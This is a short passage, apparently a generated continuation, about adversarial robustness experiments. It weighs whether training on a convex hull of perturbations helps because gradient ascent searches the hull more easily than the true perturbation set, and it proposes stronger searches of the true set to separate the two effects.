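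When a set is too large to try every perturbation, the same experiment would also measure how well each set is searched. The hull might then give better robustness on the true set, despite its extra inputs, because gradient ascent searches the hull more effectively. Separating the two effects would require repeating the comparison with increasingly strong searches of the true set to see whether the hull's advantage disappears.
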